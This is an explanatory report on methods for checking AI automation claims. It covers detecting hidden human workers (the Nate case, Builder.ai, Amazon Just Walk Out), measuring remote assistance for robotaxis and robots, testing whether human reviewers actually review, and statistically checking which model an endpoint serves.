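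A notice saying that people *may* answer does not reveal which replies come from them. This limits a problem a founder might raise, that users behave differently when they know a person is reading, which would spoil the test. The small distortion that remains hardly matters for a restaurant booking. It might matter a good deal for a therapy or companionship app, though those users also have the most reason to want to know that a person may be reading.

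Many firms still do not disclose the human labour behind their AI. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?* (2022), the sociologist Gemma Newlands concluded from existing literature and case studies that AI vendors keep this labour out of sight to attract funding and avoid uncomfortable questions. Tubaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in platforms' marketing, which openly offered data labelling but tended not to mention workers impersonating AI. Workers can do exactly the same work in an honest trial as in a deception, which prosecutors allege in the Nate case, but the company tells its customers and investors different things.

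### Workers who use AI for human work

Buyers of human work have the opposite problem, because the workers may be using AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records, which reveal pasted text, and a classifier trained to recognise machine writing. Language models summarise well, so the rate for other tasks could be quite different, and models have improved greatly since the study.

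Newer research has looked more at workers' reasons than at rates. For *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), researchers interviewed five crowd workers and four social scientists about AI's effect on the quality of crowd work and showed them a possible alternative, in which an AI "digital twin" of a worker openly does some of the work. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) draws on interviews with 41 freelancers about whether they use AI and tell clients about it. Neither set of interviews can show how common undisclosed use is, since people who agree to discuss it may not be typical.

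Undisclosed chatbot use can also undermine a promise of human review. If an operator pastes each case into a chatbot and approves whatever comes back, no person has reviewed the cases, even though the payroll lists a reviewer.

Asia's employer sold conversation written by people, and periodically asked its operators to prove they were human to check that they were not bots. Once, Asia was so used to his persona that he argued he was a real woman, with periods and a dating history, so all the proof he gave was false even though he was human.

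## Testing whether people are secretly doing the work

Those studies started with workers and sometimes traced them to a product, but a buyer starts with a product and usually doesn't know whether it has hidden workers, let alone which country they are in. The case of Nate, a shopping app, is a useful guide to what to look for, because US authorities have described in detail how they think its founder, Albert Saniger, hid the people doing the work.

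### The Nate case

Most of the details are allegations from the SEC's civil *Complaint* (2025) and a criminal indictment, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York summarised in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025). Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

Nate's app was supposed to let someone who found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's site press one button and have AI choose the size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the purchase. Nate charged $1 per transaction, according to The Information's *‘AI’ Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* (2022), the first article to cast doubt on the company.

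Saniger began raising money in spring 2019. Nate's presentation to one venture fund described a digital assistant "able to transact online without human intervention", and Saniger told another fund that an average order took 10 seconds. In February 2020 an employee of the first fund asked about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%" and that it was above 99% on the sites Nate's target customers used most. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time, and many of these workers were contractors in the Philippines. Each fund invested $4 million within five weeks of that reply.

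The fund had asked about human involvement, but the reply gave a "success" rate for "the automation piece only", on the assumption that Nate's users represented the entire world. If the fund had asked how many of the previous week's orders a person had typed in, a true answer would have been much harder to make reassuring.

An employee of the fund had also tried the app by buying something from an online retailer, and the purchase appeared to succeed. It would have appeared to succeed whether software or a person filled in the form. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He allegedly also gave them the email addresses of potential investors on a "VIP" list, so that staff could quickly complete any orders those people placed later.

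Most of Nate's employees did not know how little the software did. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and sometimes justified this by calling the data a "trade secret". In June 2021 an automation employee confirmed to him in a Slack message that the rate was "essentially zero". That month, Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million and Saniger sold $3 million of his shares.

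Prosecutors say hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases. A natural disaster there in October 2021 left Nate with a backlog of orders, and Saniger told an employee to set up a backup call centre in Romania, according to a passage of the indictment quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025). The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025) reports that problems with the app continued for months afterwards. In autumn 2021, Nate's engineers also built bots, simple programs that can complete purchases only on websites they have been prepared for. Saniger had earlier told investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots".

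In June 2022, The Information reported that workers had completed between 60% and 100% of Nate's checkouts by hand in 2021, a figure that Nate called "incorrect", according to Sato (2022) in *Creators say shopping app Nate ran off with their promised earnings*. Quinn Emanuel writes that Saniger continued to say that people handled only payment risks, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". Nate could not complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

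Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel reported that he was free on a $250,000 bond, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. The SEC's civil case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. Quinn Emanuel calls Saniger's the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement, so it may be the first in which defense lawyers challenge this kind of evidence in court.

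### Testing from outside

The standby engineers and the VIP list could mislead only people Nate knew were investors. Other customers could have noticed a problem because, according to The Information, workers sometimes placed orders hours after the customer had pressed the button.

A tester should look like an ordinary customer, with an email address, phone number, payment card and delivery address that the seller can't connect to an investor or auditor. The tester can then place the same order in the same minute from a known account and an anonymous one. If the known account's orders are consistently faster, the seller is probably giving it priority. But the known customer may be paying for faster service, or the seller may be checking new accounts for card fraud, which is a legitimate reason to involve a person. Letting each account age and leaving its first few purchases out of the results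 keeps fraud checks from distorting the comparison. A buyer with a contract can get permission in advance for unannounced tests.

Response times should come from a clock that the seller does not control. With Nate, a tester could have compared the time of the button press with the time on the retailer's confirmation email. Some retailers are slow to send this email, so the tester would also have needed to buy a few items directly from the same shops to measure the usual delay. The distribution of times is more useful than the average. An average of three minutes could mean that every order took three minutes, or that nine in ten took 10 seconds and the rest took 28 minutes.

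Fast orders are better evidence than slow ones of whether a person is doing the work. Filling in a checkout form by hand takes a minute or two, so if the retailer confirms an order five seconds after the button press, software almost certainly placed it. A slow order could be due to a person, a queue, a slow website, a failed first attempt, or an AI agent that works through the pages one click at a time, which can take many minutes. Some sellers also add delays on purpose, for example to make a chatbot seem more natural. A seller who wants to hide human work could delay every automated order by a few minutes so that it looks like the ones people handle.

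Sending a burst of orders can help show whether people are doing the work, because a company can add servers in minutes but can't add trained staff that quickly. Suppose nine people are on duty and each order takes four minutes. If 300 orders arrive at once, the last one will finish after about two and a quarter hours. Software running 50 browsers at once, at a minute per order, would finish in six minutes. However, software can also be slow if its model supplier limits the number of requests or if retailers block rapid purchases. Repeating the burst at a different time of day can help distinguish these cases, since a fixed limit on requests stays the same while the number of staff on duty usually changes.

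Few testers can afford 300 purchases, and the seller might mistake that many orders for an attack. A business customer can send its own backlog instead, and other testers can watch for surges in demand. In late 2021, Nate gave new customers $50 to spend. People opened multiple accounts to collect it, and orders surged until around Christmas. Someone who placed a few orders before, during and after the promotion could have compared the delays.

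Testing at night only works if it is night for the workers. Midnight in New York is around midday in Manila, so a tester should spread orders across the whole week and look for delays that recur at the same hours. Public holidays are also useful, provided the tester checks the calendars of several countries where call centres are common. The October 2021 disaster in the Philippines was an unplanned test. If a New York company's orders slow down during such a disaster, hidden workers there are a likely explanation, although the company might only have its customer support there. A lack of delays proves little, because the workers labelling shoplifting clips in Madagascar covered nights and weekends, and Nate had staff in two countries after it opened its Romanian centre.

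Unusual inputs have become less useful for detecting hidden human work. In 2021 a tester could have ordered from a shop whose website was a week old. Saniger told investors in a presentation that bots crash whenever a merchant changes its site, so a successful order would have ruled out bots and left either advanced AI or, more likely at the time, a person. Today's AI agents can often use websites they have never seen. Mistakes can still provide some evidence. If a delivery label has a letter from the neighbouring key or two digits swapped, a person probably typed it, because a form-filling program copies the address exactly. People can also copy and paste, so a perfect label is not evidence of software.

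The best outside test of an app like Nate is to control the other end of the transaction. A tester can open a small web shop, buy from it through the app, and read the shop's records. These can show when the visitor arrived, roughly where the connection came from, and whether the visitor pasted or typed the address. If several orders come from home internet connections in Manila, with irregular typing and the occasional correction, people are probably placing them. No single detail is conclusive, since workers can hide their location with a VPN and an AI agent can use an ordinary browser and type one character at a time. To test a document-reading service, a tester can upload a document with a link to a page they control and see when it is opened, but security scanners open links too. All these tests should use invented personal details in case a stranger reads them.

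### How many orders to test

Suppose a seller claims that its automation rate is at least 95%. A tester can place 60 orders, determine whether software or a person handled each one, and reject the claim if people handled seven or more. If the true rate is exactly 95%, people would handle three of the orders on average, and the test would wrongly reject the claim about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, people would handle 12 on average, and the test would correctly reject the claim about 97% of the time.

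The test is much worse at catching smaller exaggerations. A seller whose true rate is 90% will fail it only about 39% of the time. Lowering the threshold to five would catch more of these sellers, but would also raise the false alarm rate to 18%.

Five test orders are enough to detect a case as extreme as the one alleged against Nate. If 95% of orders are automated, as claimed, people will handle two or more of the five only about 2% of the time, whereas they will handle all five if none are automated.

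Passing the 60-order test only weakly supports the claim, because a seller with a 90% automation rate usually passes. The rule of three gives a stricter standard. If a tester finds no human work in *n* orders, they can be 95% confident that the true share of human work is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true share is *p*, the chance of seeing no human work in *n* orders is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Sixty orders without human work therefore support a claim of 95% automation, but a claim of 99% needs 300.

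The 60 orders should resemble what customers buy, because a seller can dispute a result by saying that the tester chose odd shops. Saniger's reply to the fund gave a higher rate for some sites than for others. Deliberately unusual orders belong in a separate group. The tester should also spread the 60 orders over several weeks, since 20 orders placed during a single outage may all go to people because of it.

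These calculations assume that the tester can correctly tell whether software or a person handled each order. Suppose a tester recognises every order that people handle but also mistakes one automated order in ten for human work. An honest seller that automates 95% of its orders would then fail about 79% of the time. If the tester instead never mistakes automated orders for human work but misses half of the orders people handle, the chance of catching a seller that automates 80% falls from 97% to 39%.

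A tester who is unsure should say so. Suppose that of 60 orders, 20 were too fast for a person, five showed clear signs of typing by hand, and 35 could have been either. The share of human work in the sample is between 8% and 67%. This does not settle a claim of 95% automation, but the tester can ask the seller about the 35 unclear orders.

### Checking from the inside

The most useful record is the job log, which should have a row for every order showing when it arrived, when each later step happened, and which program or staff account carried out that step. An auditor should ask for the raw rows rather than a summary, because whoever wrote the summary has already decided which interventions to count. Presto's figures, for example, left out the agents abroad.

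The auditor can use the outside test to check the log. Afterward, the auditor asks for the rows for the 60 anonymous orders and compares them with the retailers' confirmations. If a row is missing or its time contradicts a confirmation email, the log is incomplete or wrong. If an order is logged as placed by software but the tester's own shop recorded someone typing by hand, the auditor should ask for the records of the server involved and of the staff accounts in use at that minute. The seller should not learn which accounts were the tester's until it has handed over a full copy of the log.

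If the company has an automation dashboard, the auditor should watch an ordinary engineer open it, and should ask for its history, its definitions and the list of people with access. A company may reasonably want to keep its automation rate from competitors, but a confidentiality agreement deals with that. Refusing to show the rate to an investor who has signed one is a bad sign, though it doesn't prove the rate is low.

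Interviews need to include people who know how the work gets done. Saniger allegedly told Nate's engineers not to report the AI's progress to the sales staff, who could therefore have sincerely told an investor that it worked. The engineers who maintain the automation, customer support staff who hear about late orders, and former employees are better witnesses. Questions about particular events, such as what happened to orders during the last outage or who came in to work when sales doubled, are harder to answer falsely than "Is it automated?", and the auditor can check the answers against the log.

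### Matching hours and bills to orders

A seller that falsifies its logs still has to pay its workers, so an auditor can calculate how much human work the claimed automation rate would require and compare it with the labor the company buys. The hours needed are the number of orders, times the share that people handle, times the minutes per order, divided by 60. The table assumes 100,000 orders a month, four minutes per order and a working month of 160 hours.

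| Automation rate | Orders people handle | Hours of work | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 6,667 | 42 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 3,333 | 21 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 1,333 | 8 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 333 | 2 |

Paying 42 workers casts serious doubt on a seller's claim of 95% automation, but paying five may not. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 730 hours a month, or nearly five full-time workers, however few orders arrive.

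At four minutes per order, contractors who billed 3,000 hours in a month could have handled at most 45,000 of the 100,000 orders, so software must have handled at least 55%. This result depends heavily on the time per order. At two minutes, the same hours would cover 90,000 orders. The auditor should time the work, from the log or by watching it, rather than accept the seller's estimate.

Prosecutors refer to hundreds of Nate contractors without saying how many worked at the same time. If 200 worked full time and took four minutes per order, they could have completed 480,000 purchases a month. If Nate had really automated 95% of orders, it would have needed 9.6 million orders a month to keep them all busy, but The Information reported that its transaction volumes never took off.

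Invoices can understate human work if the seller pays through an intermediary, or if an affiliate employs the workers. Checking who has logins to the order system can help, because workers need accounts even when another company pays them. Invoices can also overstate the work, because contractors may bill for hours they did not spend on orders, including time spent preparing training data or answering support calls.

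The auditor can also check the company's bills for AI models. Running a few typical orders through the software gives a cost per order, which the auditor can multiply by the number of orders the company claims to automate each month. At $0.20 per order, automating 95,000 orders would cost $19,000 a month, while a bill of $400 would cover only 2,000. If the software doesn't use a paid model, the auditor should look for rented processors or for simple bots that cost almost nothing to run. A bill of the right size doesn't prove that the software does the work, because a company can run a model on every order and still have a person redo it.

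### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Outsiders can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a large workforce, as they did with Builder.ai, a London-based company backed by Microsoft that built apps for other businesses. After it collapsed in 2025, many news outlets reported that its AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India. IBTimes UK's *Builder.ai Collapses* quoted a LinkedIn post saying that the company "had no AI" and was just a group of Indian developers.

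After talking to former Builder.ai engineers, Orosz (2025) used *The Pulse #137* to withdraw his newsletter's report from the week before that the company had faked its AI with 700 engineers. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, he gives a full account, reporting that about 15 engineers built a working code generator on top of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Builder.ai separately employed between 500 and 1,000 developers through outsourcing firms in several countries to build its customers' apps, and Orosz thinks the figure of 700 probably came from there. The Financial Times traced the viral claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

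Builder.ai's brochure, *Putting the AI into Builder.ai*, advertises a combination of AI and "exceptionally talented human developers", and explains that people customise the code and test the app. A customer who read it would have known that people were involved, but might still have overestimated the AI's share of the work.

Orosz also argues that the story was implausible because developers writing code by hand would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to respond, which would have given them away, and because by 2024 a language model could do the job better and more cheaply. The real code generator also took a few minutes, which weakens the argument about speed, since a customer timing the responses might have wrongly concluded that a person was typing. The argument about cost is stronger for 2024 than for 2021, when Builder.ai first presented Natasha. The engineers' testimony is the best evidence,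 though they had their own reputations to protect.

The documented problems at Builder.ai were financial, and a company can mislead investors about its revenue and still have working AI. Builder.ai told lenders to expect $220 million in sales for 2024, but actual sales were about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). US investigators later sought a former finance chief's communications with the company's auditor, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025).

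An auditor who only counted Builder.ai's developers would have found hundreds and might have believed the viral story. The company's computing bills could have misled an auditor the other way, by suggesting heavy use of AI. It owed Amazon $88 million and Microsoft about $30 million, according to ITPro's *'The latest example of FOMO investing'*. But it also hosted its customers' apps, so much of that debt may have had nothing to do with AI.

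Even the developers' invoices were unreliable. Builder.ai's software flagged contractors who billed for eight hours but had been active for less, and a former associate product director said it took nearly two years to bring the fraud under control. An auditor would have needed to match the billed hours to the activity records, and then to the apps the developers were building, to tell whether they were doing work that customers had openly paid people to do or work that Natasha was supposed to do.

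## Checking how much a system does on its own and how much a person reviews

The automation rate is the share of tasks that no person worked on. If a robotaxi drives ten miles and a remote worker tells it once whether a road is closed, the trip counts the same as one that a person steers the whole way. Autonomy is a matter of degree, so a checker also needs to know what people do, how often they do it, and what would happen if they didn't.

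### Five kinds of human involvement

| What the person does | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the machine from elsewhere | A remote driver moves a stuck robotaxi | Minutes or miles under remote control; network delay |
| Gives advice that the machine can reject | A remote worker suggests a path around an obstacle | Requests per 1,000 miles; share of answers that changed what the machine did; time from request to answer |
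| Approves an action before it happens | A manager signs off a refund proposed by a software agent | Share of actions that wait for approval; approval time; share overruled |
| Corrects the result afterwards | A clerk fixes a wrong receipt | Share of results changed; how long the error stood |
| Supervises on site, ready to take over | A safety driver sits in the car | Takeovers per 1,000 miles; people per machine |

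A product can involve people in several of these ways at once, and companies can disagree about which one applies. The most useful questions are whether the system can reject a person's instruction and what it does if nobody responds. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to a US senator, Interiano (2026) answers both for his company's self-driving trucks. A truck acts on a remote worker's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and if no response comes, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, another self-driving company, remote staff can also approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, which is closer to approval than to advice.

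### Remote staff behind robotaxis

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven US self-driving companies to ask how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. The companies did disclose other details. The day after Markey sent his letters, the chief safety officer of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told a Senate hearing that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

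Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough figures for a rough check of how much its remote assistants could be doing. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for about 43 vehicles. Each week, the vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides, which is about ten miles of driving per ride. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. If the figure of 70 is right, remote workers cannot be steering the cars for more than a small part of the time. They could still be advising them often, since 106 seconds is enough for five 20-second answers on every ride.

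In its reply to Markey, Waymo called how often its cars request help a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number would not show how well the software drives, because a car may request help when it could proceed confidently, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that ended with a person changing the vehicle's plan, which Markey had asked for too.

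In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, visiting one site for several days. According to Waymo, the auditors examined whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo followed industry best practice. An audit like this is better evidence of what the staff do than a letter from the company, but it does not show how often they do it.

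Some companies also allow remote control. Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo told Markey that this had never happened outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told him that its staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. One of Tesla's crash reports to the federal road safety regulator is categorized as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. So a buyer who asks Tesla whether remote staff ever drive the car should expect a yes, and also needs to ask how many times and for how long.

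For remote advice, the time from the request to a usable answer matters more than network delay. Waymo reported a median one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Markey's office treats the longer delay as a safety risk, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice. Waymo says a usable answer takes a matter of seconds on average, but the average can be low even if some days are very bad. During a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle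 Regulations* (2026). A buyer should ask for the times of the slowest 1% of responses and the figures from the worst day of the year.

All seven companies also told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Yet federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Anyone counting interventions should therefore also record whether the advice was right.

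Staffing ratios also go out of date. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 357,000 a week, close to its weekly total for all its cities in February, so the ratio of one assistant for every 43 vehicles may no longer hold. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles carried no passenger, so the rate of requests for assistance per mile would be just over half the rate per passenger mile, even if every request came with a passenger on board.

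### Robots with a person at the controls

A humanoid robot can be autonomous in one skill and remotely controlled in another. Bloomberg reported that at a Tesla event in October 2024, staff remotely operated some functions of the company's Optimus robots while AI handled the walking. A guest who saw a robot walk up and pour a drink might reasonably have concluded that it did both by itself.

The robotics company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried it found that a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled the robot for every chore she saw, and that putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. 1X replied that NEO would do most chores alone by the time customers received it, that operators would take over only with the owner's permission, and that it needed data from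 real homes to improve. The useful measure for an owner is the share of the robot's working minutes spent under remote control, because an operator who controls one robot cannot serve 40 others at the same time, and because a stranger can see into the house during those minutes.

A buyer can test whether someone is controlling the robot remotely by switching off its Wi-Fi and mobile connections. If it can still load the dishwasher, nobody is. If it stops, that proves little, because its AI model may run in a data centre, and the buyer should ask for the log of operator sessions. For a demonstration, a buyer can ask for a continuous on-screen label showing who controls each function, and choose the chore on the day.

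### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system of cameras and shelf sensors that lets shoppers leave without stopping at a till. In April 2024 The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in 2022, against an internal target of 50 or fewer. That figure came from a person who had worked on the technology. The Information also reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system.

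Amazon called the account inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system, and validated only the small minority of visits in which the software could not confidently determine the purchases. It also denied that anyone watched shoppers live.

Both accounts could be partly right, because "review" could mean either labelling video of finished sales for training or deciding what a shopper took before Amazon charges for it. Only the second lowers the automation rate. The accounts may also describe different periods, since the reported figure was for 2022 and Amazon answered in 2024.

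A log with one row per visit would easily settle the dispute. Each row would show when the shopper left, when a person first opened the video, whether that person changed the list of items, and when Amazon issued the receipt. If someone opened the video before the receipt went out, the sale needed human help. If someone opened it afterward, the review was a correction if it changed the receipt and training if it didn't. Outsiders can only measure how long receipts take to arrive, and a slow receipt is weak evidence that a person was involved.

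### When asking for help looks like failure

For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning each time the car left autonomous mode because of a fault or for safety. California dropped the requirement in rules adopted in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the counts gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. A careful test driver who took over early made the company's figures worse. The industry had its own interest in having less to report, but the criticism is sound.

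The same problem affects any comparison of intervention rates. Suppose two invented systems each process 1,000 invoices:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a person for help | 100 | 20 |
| Got right without help | 891 | 911 |
| Got wrong without asking | 9 | 69 |

System B has a lower intervention rate and gets more invoices right without help, but it also makes 60 more errors that nobody has been told about. If each request for help costs $2 in staff time, A's 80 extra requests cost $160, so A is the better buy if an unnoticed error costs more than about $2.67.

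The vendor's log would include the first two rows but not the third, because a system that fails silently doesn't record a failure. To find the third, the buyer has to check a random sample of the results that no person touched. Among 200 such results, the buyer would expect to find about two errors from A and 14 from B.

For each task, the log should therefore record:

1. whether the system asked for help, and what it was going to do before the answer arrived
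2. whether a person stepped in without being asked
3. whether the person's answer changed what the system did
4. how long the system waited and how long the person worked
5. whether the final result was right, according to someone who did not know which system produced it

The planned action in the first item shows whether the system needed the help. If A had the right answer in 60 of its 100 requests for help, its vendor could safely let it ask less often. Without that record, the vendor can lower the intervention rate just by making the system ask less often, and nobody can tell whether the software has improved.

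California's replacement measures avoid part of this problem. Companies must now report immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Other road users can see these stops, so a company would find them hard to hide. But a car that gets moving again after a remote assistant's advice does not meet the definition. According to the California State Assembly, the reports must list the efforts made to move the car before a person drove it, so they should mention advice mainly when it failed. The public still won't learn how often the cars request remote advice.

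California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the reporting rules as part of a broader package that also sets standards for remote staff and lets the department restrict where a company's vehicles operate. In November 2026 the department banned Waymo from state freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Under California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a company testing its vehicles can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. This gives the department evidence that Markey could not obtain by letter.

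### Trying out a software agent

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as reading an email, looking up an order and issuing a refund. Vendors often sell agents as autonomous and quote a "resolution rate". The best check is a trial on the buyer's own tasks, because the vendor's figure comes from other customers' tasks.

The buyer should draw the tasks at random from its recent queue, including badly written and incomplete ones, and not show them to the vendor beforehand. The vendor should keep the same version of the product throughout the trial, and the buyer should write down in advance what counts as a correct result. Running some tasks several times helps, because an agent can process a refund correctly once and get the same refund wrong the next time. These repeats should run in a test copy of the system so that no customer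 receives two refunds. The vendor's staff should either have no access to the trial or use named accounts that log everything they do.

Escalations, retries and corrections need separate counts. An escalation is a task the agent hands to a person. A retry is another attempt after a failure. If the agent retries by itself, nobody has intervened, though the buyer may pay for the extra computing. If an employee rewrites the instruction and restarts the agent, that is an intervention. A correction is a change staff make after the agent reports success, and it can come weeks later when a customer complains.

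Suppose a company gives an agent 200 support tickets. The agent escalates 30, and employees take over another 20 because they see it going wrong. It closes the other 150, but an employee had to restart it on 12 of those, and in the next two weeks staff find that it handled 18 others incorrectly. The vendor can say that 85% of tickets needed no escalation, but the agent correctly finished only 120 of the 200 (60%) by itself.

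The company also needs to know how much work the system saved. Suppose employees would have spent ten minutes on each ticket, or 2,000 minutes in all.

| Staff work during the trial | Tickets | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| Takeovers | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Restarts | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Corrections | 18 | 25 | 450 |

The total is 1,146 minutes, a saving of 43%. Escalated tickets take longer than ordinary ones because the employee first has to work out what the agent has already done. The 18 corrections take more time than the 30 escalations, so an agent that escalated more of its doubtful tickets might save more time. If an employee also spends two minutes checking each of the 200 results, the saving falls to 23%.

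### When a company promises human review

Some companies promise that a person reviews every decision. The US health insurer Cigna's promise came into dispute in March 2023, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. When they did not match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. Citing internal records, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to sign off 50 denials at once.

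Cigna said that ProPublica had mischaracterised PxDx, which it called a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and helped it pay doctors faster. It also pointed out that the checks took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care, though a patient could still be left with the bill. A doctor may indeed have little to add when the only question is whether a code is on a list. But in that case the software is denying the claim, and the doctor's signature suggests a medical judgement that nobody made.

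Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, in part because the patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

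### Testing the reviewers

An auditor can check a promise of human review using only the number of decisions and the number of reviewers. ProPublica reported that one Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. If the doctor did nothing else for 160 working hours, each claim could have received at most 9.6 seconds on average.

If the company logs review times, the auditor should look at their distribution and at which documents the reviewer opened. A 300-word file takes over a minute to read, so an approval after three seconds means the reviewer did not read it. Some quick decisions are reasonable, for example on an exact duplicate of an earlier claim. Long times are weaker evidence of reading, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

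The next figure is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change. A rate near zero could mean the system is excellent or the reviewers approve everything. To tell which, the auditor can have independent experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendations. If the experts find 5% of the recommendations wrong and the reviewers override only 0.1%, the reviewers are catching at most one error in 50. The auditor can also compare reviewers who receive cases at random. If one overrides the system in 6% of cases and another never does, at least one of them is probably not reviewing properly.

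An auditor can test the reviewers directly by planting cases in which the system's recommendation is known to be wrong and counting how many they catch. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into scans of bags. The planted cases should look like ordinary ones, contain the kinds of mistakes the system makes, and go through the normal queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching a customer. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the measured catch rate is 40%, and the true rate is probably between about 28% and 54%. The auditor also has to count how often reviewers overrule correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

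Reviewers may read more carefully when they know a test is under way, so a company should plant a few errors in the work they review throughout the year. Even if reviewers catch most of the errors, they may be relying on a chatbot.

Finally, the auditor can leave a few harmless test cases unreviewed. If the system still issues decisions on them, it does not wait for a person's review, even if the seller says it does.

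## Testing which model is answering

Payroll records and planted errors can show what people do behind a product, but not which model wrote an answer. A customer who pays for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can't tell from a single paragraph whether the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote it instead. Testers therefore collect many answers from the suspect endpoint and compare them statistically with answers from a reference model.

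### What the test assumes

The test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the provider is honest. Under this assumption, for every prompt, the suspect endpoint gives each possible answer with the same probability as the reference model. The alternative hypothesis is that the probabilities differ for at least some prompts. Testers usually set the false alarm rate at 5% or 1%.

An honest provider can fail this test. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how predictable a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.5 it squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%. If "blue" has a probability of 50% and "green" 20%, "blue" is 2.5 times as likely as "green" at temperature 1 and 6.25 times as likely at 0.5. A tester who samples the reference at one setting and the suspect at the other will find a clear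 difference between two copies of the same model. Hidden instructions, different server software and rounded weights change the probabilities too. Researchers disagree about which of these differences should count against a provider, and this explains much of why their results differ.

### Why the model's own name is weak evidence

A model can give its name reliably only if its maker trained it to, or if the provider put the name in its instructions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave the wrong name or maker when asked. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered "GPT-4", and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker. These models probably learned the names from training data that included text about or by other chatbots. A tester who believed their answers would have wrongly accused the providers of serving a different model.

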